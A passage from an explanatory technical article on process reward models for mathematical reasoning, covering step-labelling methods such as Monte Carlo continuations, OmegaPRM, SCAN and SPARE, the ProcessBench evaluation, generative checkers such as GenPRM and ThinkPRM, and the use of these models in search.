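This takes three checks and 24 continuations instead of eight checks and 64 continuations. The reduction is larger for longer solutions, and one with 16 steps needs four checks and 32 continuations instead of 16 checks and 128 continuations. For $M$ steps and $k$ continuations per check, the number of continuations is proportional to $k\log M$ instead of $kM$.

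The search assumes that every check is correct, and one wrong check can send it to the wrong half of the solution. If the first four steps are sound but the completer reaches the right answer from step 4 only 25% of the time, all eight continuations will fail about 10% of the time. When they do, the search will report an error somewhere in those four steps. Checking every step would at least show that later steps sometimes lead to the right answer.

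OmegaPRM also keeps every continuation in a tree, so that it can search a failed one later without starting again. To choose the next one, it combines a bonus for rarely visited parts of the tree with this score:

$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-m} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

Here $m$ is the success rate at the point where the continuation began, and $\ell$ is the continuation's length in tokens. A failed 500-token continuation scores 0.76 if it began at a point where 75% of continuations succeed, and 0.54 if it began where 25% do. The method therefore favours mistakes that the completer should have avoided, much as PRM800K favoured convincing wrong answers.

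With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labelled examples using OmegaPRM, compared with 200,000 by checking every step. The 75-fold gain comes from reusing continuations as well as from the binary search. Many of the examples share the same opening steps, so the figure probably overstates the gain in useful variety. The team trained on a random sample of 1.5 million OmegaPRM examples.

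A later paper, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), proposes starting the search at a point that depends on the question's difficulty instead of always in the middle. In the paper's illustration, this finds an error in two checks instead of three.

### What the continuations measure

Monte Carlo labels measure whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid, but it gives the correct value, 1/4, so nearly every continuation reaches the right answer and the step is labelled correct. A strong model can also correct an earlier mistake as it completes the solution, which makes the invalid step look valid.

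On hard problems, valid steps can also be labelled wrong. If a completer reaches the correct answer from a valid step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in 66% of cases, and the step will be labelled wrong.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both kinds of mistake on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. They ran eight continuations from each step with four completers. They also had each completer attempt every question 16 times and called its success rate self-confidence.

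Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved. For the 7B Qwen2.5-Math model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved, which fits its ability to repair mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B's late labels were spread more evenly across questions. On questions that a completer usually solved, it tended to place the error only a step or so late.

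### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with Monte Carlo continuations and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each step. They also trained reward models on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K.

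The table gives scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, ordered from easiest to hardest. Each score is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one.

| Labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
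| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on the easy problems and very poorly on the hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41% of correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. This would be expected if many valid steps on hard problems had been labelled as wrong.

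Monte Carlo and the judge can be compared directly because both labelled the same solutions. The human result is harder to interpret because PRM800K contains different solutions, chosen to be difficult. But human labels had an advantage even with less than a third as many samples, all from MATH, and that advantage carried over to harder problems.

The papers on Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both reported better results than PRM800K, but their tests counted correct final answers. A reward model can do well on such tests by predicting the answer instead of checking the steps. In the Qwen team's test of that kind, the Monte Carlo model beat the PRM800K model 65.9 to 64.9, but trailed it by 16 points on ProcessBench.

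The team then combined the two automatic methods with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the continuations and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and a model trained on them matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons. It can't remove labeling mistakes that both methods make, and it needs a 72-billion-parameter judge as well as all the continuations. The Qwen process reward models released in January 2025 use this filter.

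### Hard or soft labels

In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million solutions, and the filter kept 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team argues that a valid step should count as fully correct, and that a soft label such as 0.4 trains the reward model to score it too low. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation for a step to pass, and results got worse as they required more.

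Luo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than hard ones for OmegaPRM, the reverse of the Qwen team's result. Their reward model classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. A third model, trained to prefer one next step over another, reached 64.2%. The two teams' results aren't directly comparable, because the Qwen team found an advantage for hard labels only after a judge had removed many doubtful cases. Luo and colleagues used no judge and left out only questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer.

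### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

SCAN labels steps without a judge or human labelers. Ding and colleagues had a small model generate 64 or 128 solutions to each question, which also gives the model's self-confidence, $s$. If the model usually solves a question, its correct solutions go into the training set without a step-by-step check, and only its wrong solutions need continuations from each step.

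The method then divides each soft label by the self-confidence, capping the result at 1, so that a weak completer doesn't lower the labels on hard questions. Because the first step with no successful continuations tends to come slightly after the actual error, the method applies these soft labels only to that step and the two before it, and labels all earlier steps 1.

Here is an invented example in which $s$ is 0.8:

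| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful continuations out of 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SCAN label | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0 |

The real error may well be in step 4, even though the completer still reached the correct answer twice from there. Hard labeling marks that step as correct, while SCAN treats it as doubtful.

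The smaller dataset, SCAN-Base, has 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about 174 GPU-hours. SCAN-Pro adds 97,000 samples from two larger models. Ding and colleagues estimate that the labelling takes 6% of the compute used by the usual Monte Carlo procedure. Reward models trained on SCAN-Base and SCAN-Pro average 56.8 and 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K.

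The paper's abstract describes this as a 39.2-point improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower figure is the base model's score when prompted to find errors, so most of the gain comes from training any reward model. The SCAN-Pro model beats the model trained on PRM800K's human labels by 2.6 points, and nearly all of that advantage comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN-Pro model scores 45.9 and the PRM800K model scores 50.7. The SCAN-Pro model also accepts fewer than half of the correct solutions there, so Monte Carlo labels are still weak on hard problems.

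*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) handles the two kinds of mistake separately. First, a language-model judge looks for continuations that revisit and correct an earlier error, and lowers the inflated label of the faulty step. The remaining mistakes are mainly valid steps labelled as wrong because the completer was too weak. To find these, the method trains a reward model in several rounds. After each round, the model rescores the steps, and where its score differs greatly from the label, the method moves the label towards the score.

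The second stage works better when the first produces few wrong labels, because a confident disagreement between the reward model and a label then probably means that the label is wrong. If many labels are wrong, the reward model may have learned the same mistakes and will agree with the wrong labels.

### SPARE: comparing steps with a reference solution

Many training sets include a worked reference solution, but Monte Carlo methods use only its final answer. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives a language model both the reference solution and the solution to be labelled. In a single pass, the model explains how each step relates to the reference and marks it correct or incorrect. The model can match a step to several reference steps, which was necessary for about 20% of the steps the researchers checked by hand.

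SPARE used 4,591 tokens per solution on MATH, compared with 10,569 for continuations, and ran 2.6 times as fast. Its labels were about as accurate. They agreed with human labels 76.2% of the time on MATH, compared with 76.4% for continuations, and 87.5% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 87.3%. These agreement rates come from only 56 MATH and 30 GSM8K solutions.

When SPARE marks a step wrong, it is usually right, but it misses many errors. Continuations catch most errors but also reject many valid steps. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which would resemble the Qwen team's filter.

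Reward models trained on the labels show the same pattern. The table gives ProcessBench results for OlympiadBench, where the two repairs fail in opposite directions:

| Training labels | Base model | First errors found | Correct solutions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 |
| SCAN-Pro | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 44.2 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| SPARE | Qwen2.5 3B | 11.1 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
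| SPARE | Llama 3 8B | 3.3 | 87.6 | 6.4 |

The Llama model accepts almost everything. Rizvi and colleagues say that their models match or beat the PRM800K one, but on these problems that is true only for accepting correct solutions, and only roughly. The labels may not be the only cause, since SPARE used general-purpose base models, about 40,000 training examples and a limit of 512 tokens. SPARE also needs a good reference solution for every problem, whereas labelling steps from continuations needs only the answer.

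### Labels from formal planning and proofs

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates a dataset called PDDL2PRM from formal planning problems written in PDDL, a standard language for such tasks. Each problem lists a starting state, a goal, and the available actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. A program can therefore check whether a step is valid. In a puzzle with stacked blocks, for example, it can check whether a block is free to move.

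The planning data's labels have several levels instead of two, so the reward model can learn to predict a number for each step. The paper compares this with ordinary classification. It also compares training on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd with and without the planning data added. According to the paper, the planning data works best when combined with one of these datasets, because its labels are precise but its language is less natural and varied than theirs.

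Mathematical proofs allow a similar check if they are translated into a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line of Lean, a language whose software verifies proofs, and labels the step by whether that line passes. The check is exact for the Lean line, but an error in translation can give the written step the wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, the step correctly uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it gets a negative label because the Lean line refers to the theorem in a form the software doesn't accept.

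### What counts as a correct step

*LeanPRM* labels the first step without a proper justification as an error, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Three successive versions of one model flagged 158, 236 and then 379 errors at an earlier step than ProcessBench did. The paper attributes most of its gap on ProcessBench to this difference in definition but doesn't test the explanation directly, and the training data also changed between the first two versions.

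Definitions of a good step vary more outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, counts a step as good if it is logical to try, even if it heads in the wrong direction. It also accepts steps that correct an earlier mistake, which never appear in datasets that stop at the first error. A reward model trained on a mixture of such datasets learns from inconsistent labels for the same kind of step.

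Human checks suggest how reliable automatic labels are on other tasks:

- For writing software tests that expose bugs, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses continuations. People corrected 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%.
- For questions that require searching documents, *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter language model as the judge. On 50 examples, people agreed with 84% of its labels.

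*PRO-Step* also compared its labels with those of a frontier model, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on final answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful information. Reasoning steps made up 10% of the check, so the 0.12 figure is uncertain.

### The datasets compared

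The PRM800K and Math-Shepherd labels are public, and other teams have trained on them. Some later projects have released reward models or code, which lets outsiders test the results but not inspect every label. Public files aren't necessarily licensed for every use, so developers should check each repository's licence before training a commercial model.

| Dataset | Size | Domain | Source of the labels | What is public |
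|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | About 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions | Competition mathematics | People | Labels and instructions |
| Math-Shepherd | About 440,000 solutions | School and competition mathematics | Eight continuations per step | Labels |
| OmegaPRM | 1.5 million step labels | Competition mathematics | Continuations at points chosen by binary search | Method |
| Qwen's filtered data | 1.5 million solutions | Mathematics | Continuations and a judge, where they agree | Reward models |
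| SCAN-Pro | 197,000 samples | Competition mathematics | Continuations, adjusted for the completer's ability | Method and project page |
| SPARE | About 107,000 examples | Mathematics, multi-step questions and spatial reasoning | Comparison with a reference solution | Reward models and code |

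## How process reward models score a solution and how they are tested

A process reward model works much like a scalar reward model, but it gives a score after each step instead of one score for the whole response. A program first splits the solution into steps, usually at blank lines. The model then processes the problem and solution in a single pass, and at the break after each step, a small classifier turns the hidden state into the probability that the step is correct. The score for step 3 therefore depends only on the problem and the first three steps.

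Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from the Qwen2.5-Math chat models by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with two linear layers that output a score. They trained both models on consensus-filtered labels and released the weights in January 2025. Other developers keep the original output layer, train the model to answer "Yes" or "No" after each step, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

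A reward model trained without step labels can still check the steps of a solution. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes reading the model's score at the end of each step and judging the step by how much the score has changed since the end of the previous step.

### From step scores to a ranking

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. The usual choices are the lowest score, the product of all the scores and the score of the last step. Here are two invented solutions to the same problem:

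| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.251 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.70 |

B scores higher on the minimum because A has one very doubtful step. A scores much higher on the last step and slightly higher on the product, which also penalises B for having four slightly doubtful steps. The product penalises length too, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, the same as four steps at 0.88.

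The right way to combine step scores depends on what the training labels mean. If people or a language model judged each step, a score estimates the chance that that step is valid. A solution is sound only if all its steps are, so taking the product or minimum of the scores makes sense. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, which already reflects every earlier step. Multiplying these scores would count the same mistake several times, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for models trained on Monte Carlo labels.

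Their own results only partly support this. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks when each reward model picks one of eight solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct or its 72-billion-parameter counterpart.

| Reward model | Labels | 7B policy: last / product / minimum | 72B policy: last / product / minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
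| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | People | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Consensus filter | 66.1 / 67.6 / 67.1 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Consensus filter | 68.5 / 69.3 / 69.2 | 70.7 / 70.7 / 70.6 |

For the human and filtered labels, the product always does at least as well as the last step. For the Monte Carlo labels, the last step is clearly better in only one of the four comparisons. Most differences are less than a point, so the choice of rule usually matters less than the choice of reward model.

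*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead chooses how to combine step scores based on their type. It uses the product for models that output probabilities, including one trained on Math-Shepherd, and the minimum for models whose scores can be any real number. Multiplying unrestricted scores can give absurd results, since two negative scores have a positive product.

### ProcessBench: finding the first error

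*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step checking directly. For each solution, a model must name the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Naming a neighbouring step counts as a miss. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also divided all the solutions into steps of similar size.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the errors with the help of a reference solution. The team kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. On flawed solutions from Omni-MATH, the hardest part, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels may therefore be wrong.

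If $a$ is the share of first errors found and $b$ is the share of sound solutions accepted, their harmonic mean, called F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

On the MATH problems, Math-Shepherd's model found the first error in 18% of flawed solutions and accepted 82% of sound ones. The ordinary average of these scores is 50%, but their harmonic mean, the F1, is 2 × 18 × 82 / 100 = 29.5. A model that accepted every solution would also average 50%, but its F1 would be zero.

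These are the F1 scores of several open process reward models and two general reasoning models that received only a prompt:

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
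| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The Math-Shepherd and Skywork models do much worse on competition problems than on school mathematics. Part of Skywork's drop may come from the test procedure. Its models output scores with no fixed range, so Zheng and colleagues had to set a threshold below which a step counts as wrong, and they used the one that worked best on GSM8K. That threshold may be too strict for harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 83% of sound solutions on GSM8K and only 32% on OlympiadBench. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* sets its thresholds on the MATH problems instead, so the same model could get different scores in the two papers.

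The Qwen team built both the benchmark and the strongest reward models in the table. Qwen models also generated many of the test solutions and all of the solutions used to train those reward models. This may give the team's reward models some advantage over models trained on other styles of solution.

ProcessBench records where the first error is, but not what kind it is. *PRMBench* (2025) groups errors into three categories, which roughly cover needless steps (simplicity), incorrect steps (soundness) and subtle problems such as a missing condition (sensitivity). According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), language models created the errors by altering solutions, and people then checked the results. Inserting errors makes it possible to test for rare ones, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as Malik and colleagues found with factual mistakes. *Socratic-PRMBench*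 (2025) groups its tests by the reasoning pattern each solution uses.

### Why best-of-N can flatter answer checkers

Before ProcessBench, developers mostly tested process reward models by best-of-N, which checks only whether the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test favours models that ignore the steps.

One argument against testing process reward models with best-of-N is that policies often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, annotators found an error in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A good process reward model gives these flawed solutions low scores, and may then pick a solution with a wrong answer instead. Best-of-N counts that as a failure, but gives full credit to a model that overlooks the error and picks the flawed solution.

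Most open models overlooked faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues collected such solutions from ProcessBench and measured how often each reward model found the error. The last column below averages their results for the three harder sets, leaving out GSM8K because it has only seven such cases. Best-of-8 accuracy is for the 7-billion-parameter policy, with each process reward model's step scores multiplied to score a solution.

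| Method | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 31.5 | 13.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 42.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 | 36.6 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 66.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model | 68.9 | 38.9 | – |
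| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 | 67.9 |

The two 72-billion-parameter models are the clearest example. They are 0.4 points apart on best-of-8 and 39.4 points apart on ProcessBench, so best-of-8 reveals almost nothing about which one can find a faulty step. (To test the outcome model on ProcessBench, the team had it score each partial solution separately.)

The team also looked at which step each model scores lowest, since that score largely determines a solution's rank when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two other open models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these models were often ranking solutions by their answers. Monte Carlo training encourages this because the final step's label depends only on whether the answer is right.

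Best-of-N is still a fair test if a developer cares only about final answers. The Qwen process reward models lead on both best-of-N and the step-level test, so the results don't show that better step checking hurts answer selection. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of test together.

### GenPRM: analysis and code

Generative process reward models check each step in writing. In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model first analyses a step in words, then writes a short program to test it. The software runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model then answers "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the step's score. If a solution simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s, for example, a program could try the same method on 26/63. This gives 2/3, which is not equal to 26/63, so the method is faulty.

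GenPRM learned from only 23,000 examples, all based on problems from the MATH training set. To label the steps, Zhao and colleagues compared the completer's success rate before and after each one:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

A step counts as correct if $P_t$, the ratio of the success rate after the step to the rate before it, is at least 0.8. If the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the ratio is 0.75 and the step counts as wrong, although it would count as correct under ordinary hard labeling. The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a program for each step. The team discarded the solutions for which QwQ's verdicts did not match every label, about 51% of the total.

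The new labels raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench average from 73.2 to 75.2. Some of the gain may be chance, because the team compared thresholds on ProcessBench itself, and thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 gave 73.5 and 72.3.

Most of GenPRM's advantage comes from the written analysis. A model trained on the same data to answer only "Yes" or "No" averaged 60.0, about 15 points less than GenPRM. Running code adds much less. With eight samples per step, GenPRM averaged 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis, 79.9 when it also wrote code, and 80.5 when the software ran that code.

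As with DeepSeek-GRM, combining several samples also helps:

| Model | One sample per step | Eight samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

With eight samples, the 7-billion-parameter model beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The gains are largest on the harder problems, and the smallest model gets slightly worse on GSM8K.

GenPRM took more computation to develop than its small training set suggests. Its base models had already learned to reason from outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues also sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and between 32 and 128 continuations per step to make the labels. They released the code, models and data, so other developers can reuse that work.

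### ThinkPRM: a thousand long checks

ThinkPRM needs even fewer examples and runs no code. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 long written checks of PRM800K solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the checks, and the team kept only those that agreed with the human label on every step and were within a length limit. The 1,000 checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the number in PRM800K.

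ThinkPRM's training mainly taught the models to check solutions reliably. Before training, they sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or solved the problem themselves instead of judging the solution. Changing a few words in the prompt could change the F1 score by three or four points. After training, a check was usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long and ended with a usable verdict. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM beat scalar models trained on all of PRM800K by up to eight points.

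Using more computation to check solutions also helps. Averaging four checks per solution raised accuracy by more than five points when the smallest ThinkPRM guided a policy's search on competition problems. ThinkPRM can also recheck its work after a prompt such as "Let's verify again". Separate checks worked about as well as rechecking, or slightly better, when both used the same number of tokens.

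Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's step scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so they are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. After marking one step wrong, ThinkPRM is also more likely to mark later steps wrong. This doesn't affect ProcessBench results, which depend only on the first error, but it can distort a solution score computed by multiplying the step scores.

### Standings in 2026

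It is unclear whether any open process reward model had passed GenPRM-32B's 82.6 on ProcessBench by October 2026. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall in its comparison, although the paper's own method scored 4.2% higher on MATH. Models that need no step labels are also improving. The model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* beat a prompted language model by 8 to 14 points on the four parts of ProcessBench.

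A model may not need specialised training to score highly. In 2024, o1-mini reached 87.9 with only a prompt, and later general models can probably do better. However, general models cost more to run on every step, and many are available only through their developers' servers.

### Long reasoning and other subjects

ProcessBench provides little evidence about the long reasoning that newer models produce, in which a model may try an idea, notice a mistake and go back. Ordinary chat models wrote its solutions, which average between five and nine steps. Backtracking also makes the task less clear, because the first wrong step may do no harm if the model corrects it later, but it would still give the solution a low minimum score.

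Monte Carlo labels are almost useless for reasoning models. *Athena* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to continue solutions, and more than 98% of steps were labeled correct because the model usually recovered from earlier mistakes. This result doesn't show how well existing reward models would judge long reasoning.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is mixed. MMLU STEM, one of the seven benchmarks in the Qwen team's best-of-8 tests, has multiple-choice questions on science and engineering as well as mathematics. With the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for a majority vote. With the larger policy, the majority vote reached 84.9%, higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 82.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 76.4%.

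ThinkPRM may transfer better than scalar models to subjects outside mathematics. After training only on mathematics, it beat a scalar model trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems. But the tests had 86 and 200 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and nine questions. Khalifa and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B performed poorly on the programming problems.

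Another approach is to train on other subjects directly, as VersaPRM's developers did. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, found a way to get labels for this with few resources. A mixture-of-experts model scores its many subnetworks for each token and sends the token to a few of them. The scores of the chosen subnetworks tend to be higher and steadier in sound steps than in faulty ones. The team converted these routing scores into step scores and trained an ordinary process reward model to predict the step scores.

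They then had policies rewrite their solutions from the lowest-scoring step onward. Across six benchmarks of mathematics, code, general knowledge, logic and instruction following, the new model averaged 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than the best rival process reward model. These scores measure the rewritten solutions, so they don't show how accurately the model finds faulty steps. MR-Ben tests that more directly, with solutions in mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

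## What process reward models add to search and reinforcement learning

A process reward model can improve a policy's answers during search, where its scores decide which partial solutions the policy continues, and during reinforcement learning, where its scores become part of the reward. A scoring mistake in search may spoil one answer, but in reinforcement learning the policy can learn to repeat steps that were wrongly rewarded.

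### Searching step by step

Best-of-N sampling scores solutions only after the policy has finished them. Beam search uses the scores along the way. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per step, it works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 alternative first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The policy writes four alternative next steps for each survivor, which gives 16 partial solutions again.
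4. The program keeps the best four of these and repeats the process until the solutions are complete.
5. The program returns the highest-scoring solution or takes a vote among the final answers.

The program never returns to a partial solution it has discarded, so one bad score can remove the only sound approach. After a few rounds, all 16 partial solutions may also start with the same first step. Diverse verifier tree search reduces this risk by splitting the budget into four separate searches, each of which keeps its own best step.

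An early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), chose the search method based on each question's difficulty. At small budgets, this nearly outperformed best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

### Small policies against large ones

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven open process reward models with policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They mostly used budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI held out from PRM800K. The last column gives each policy's best reported result with a process reward model, from either best-of-N or search.

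| Policy | One answer | Majority vote | With a process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The advantage over majority voting is 27 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and less than five for the largest Qwen. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes that a good scorer can catch.

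In the paper's best-known comparison, Llama 3.2 3B outscored Llama 3.1 405B, a model 135 times its size. The small model scored 75.6 on MATH-500 (the paper elsewhere gives 78.2) and the large one 71.4. On AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the small model solved nine and the large one seven. But the large model gave only one answer to each problem, without a vote or a reward model. The 1-billion-parameter Llama also outscored the 405B model on MATH-500 when its budget was raised to 512, but it solved only three of the AIME24 problems.

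Counting only the policy's parameters also understates the size of the system. Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.0 with a 72-billion-parameter process reward model and 88.0 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The lower score is still 4.4 points above the policy's own majority vote and slightly above the majority vote of the 72-billion-parameter policy. These margins may be inflated, because the paper uses the correct answers to determine the best strategy, and a developer wouldn't have those for new questions.

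Search also helped a policy that already reasoned at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 19 AIME24 problems with one answer per problem and 25 with a process reward model. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B solved 11 even with the 72-billion-parameter scorer, so learning from a strong reasoning model helped more than search. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with this kind of search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets.

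### When search does worse than a vote

With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, search did worse than a majority vote when it used Math-Shepherd's process reward model or either of two from RLHFlow. Searches with the Skywork and Qwen process reward models kept improving as the compute budget grew.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the solutions a reward model was trained on and those the policy writes. A developer can avoid the mismatch by training a reward model on the policy's own solutions, but doing this for every policy is expensive. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the mismatch, because all seven reward models were trained on other models' outputs. The Qwen reward models were trained on Qwen solutions and still helped Llama, so being good at checking steps can make up for some mismatch. Across the reward models, search accuracy on MATH rose with step-checking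 ability, with diminishing returns.

A reward model's training data can also affect how many tokens a search uses. The two RLHFlow models differ mainly in which policy wrote their training solutions, which average 237 tokens for one model and 333 for the other. With the same policy and budget, searches guided by the model trained on the longer solutions used nearly twice as many tokens.

The best method also depends on the policy and the difficulty of the problem. For policies below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search worked better on harder ones. For the 72-billion-parameter policy, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level.

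Larger searches carry a further risk, because each additional candidate is another chance to find a step that the reward model overrates. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) points out that earlier work showed that search can help but did not establish when it stops helping. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and did not benefit GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B. This is evidence about beam search, not specifically about process reward models.

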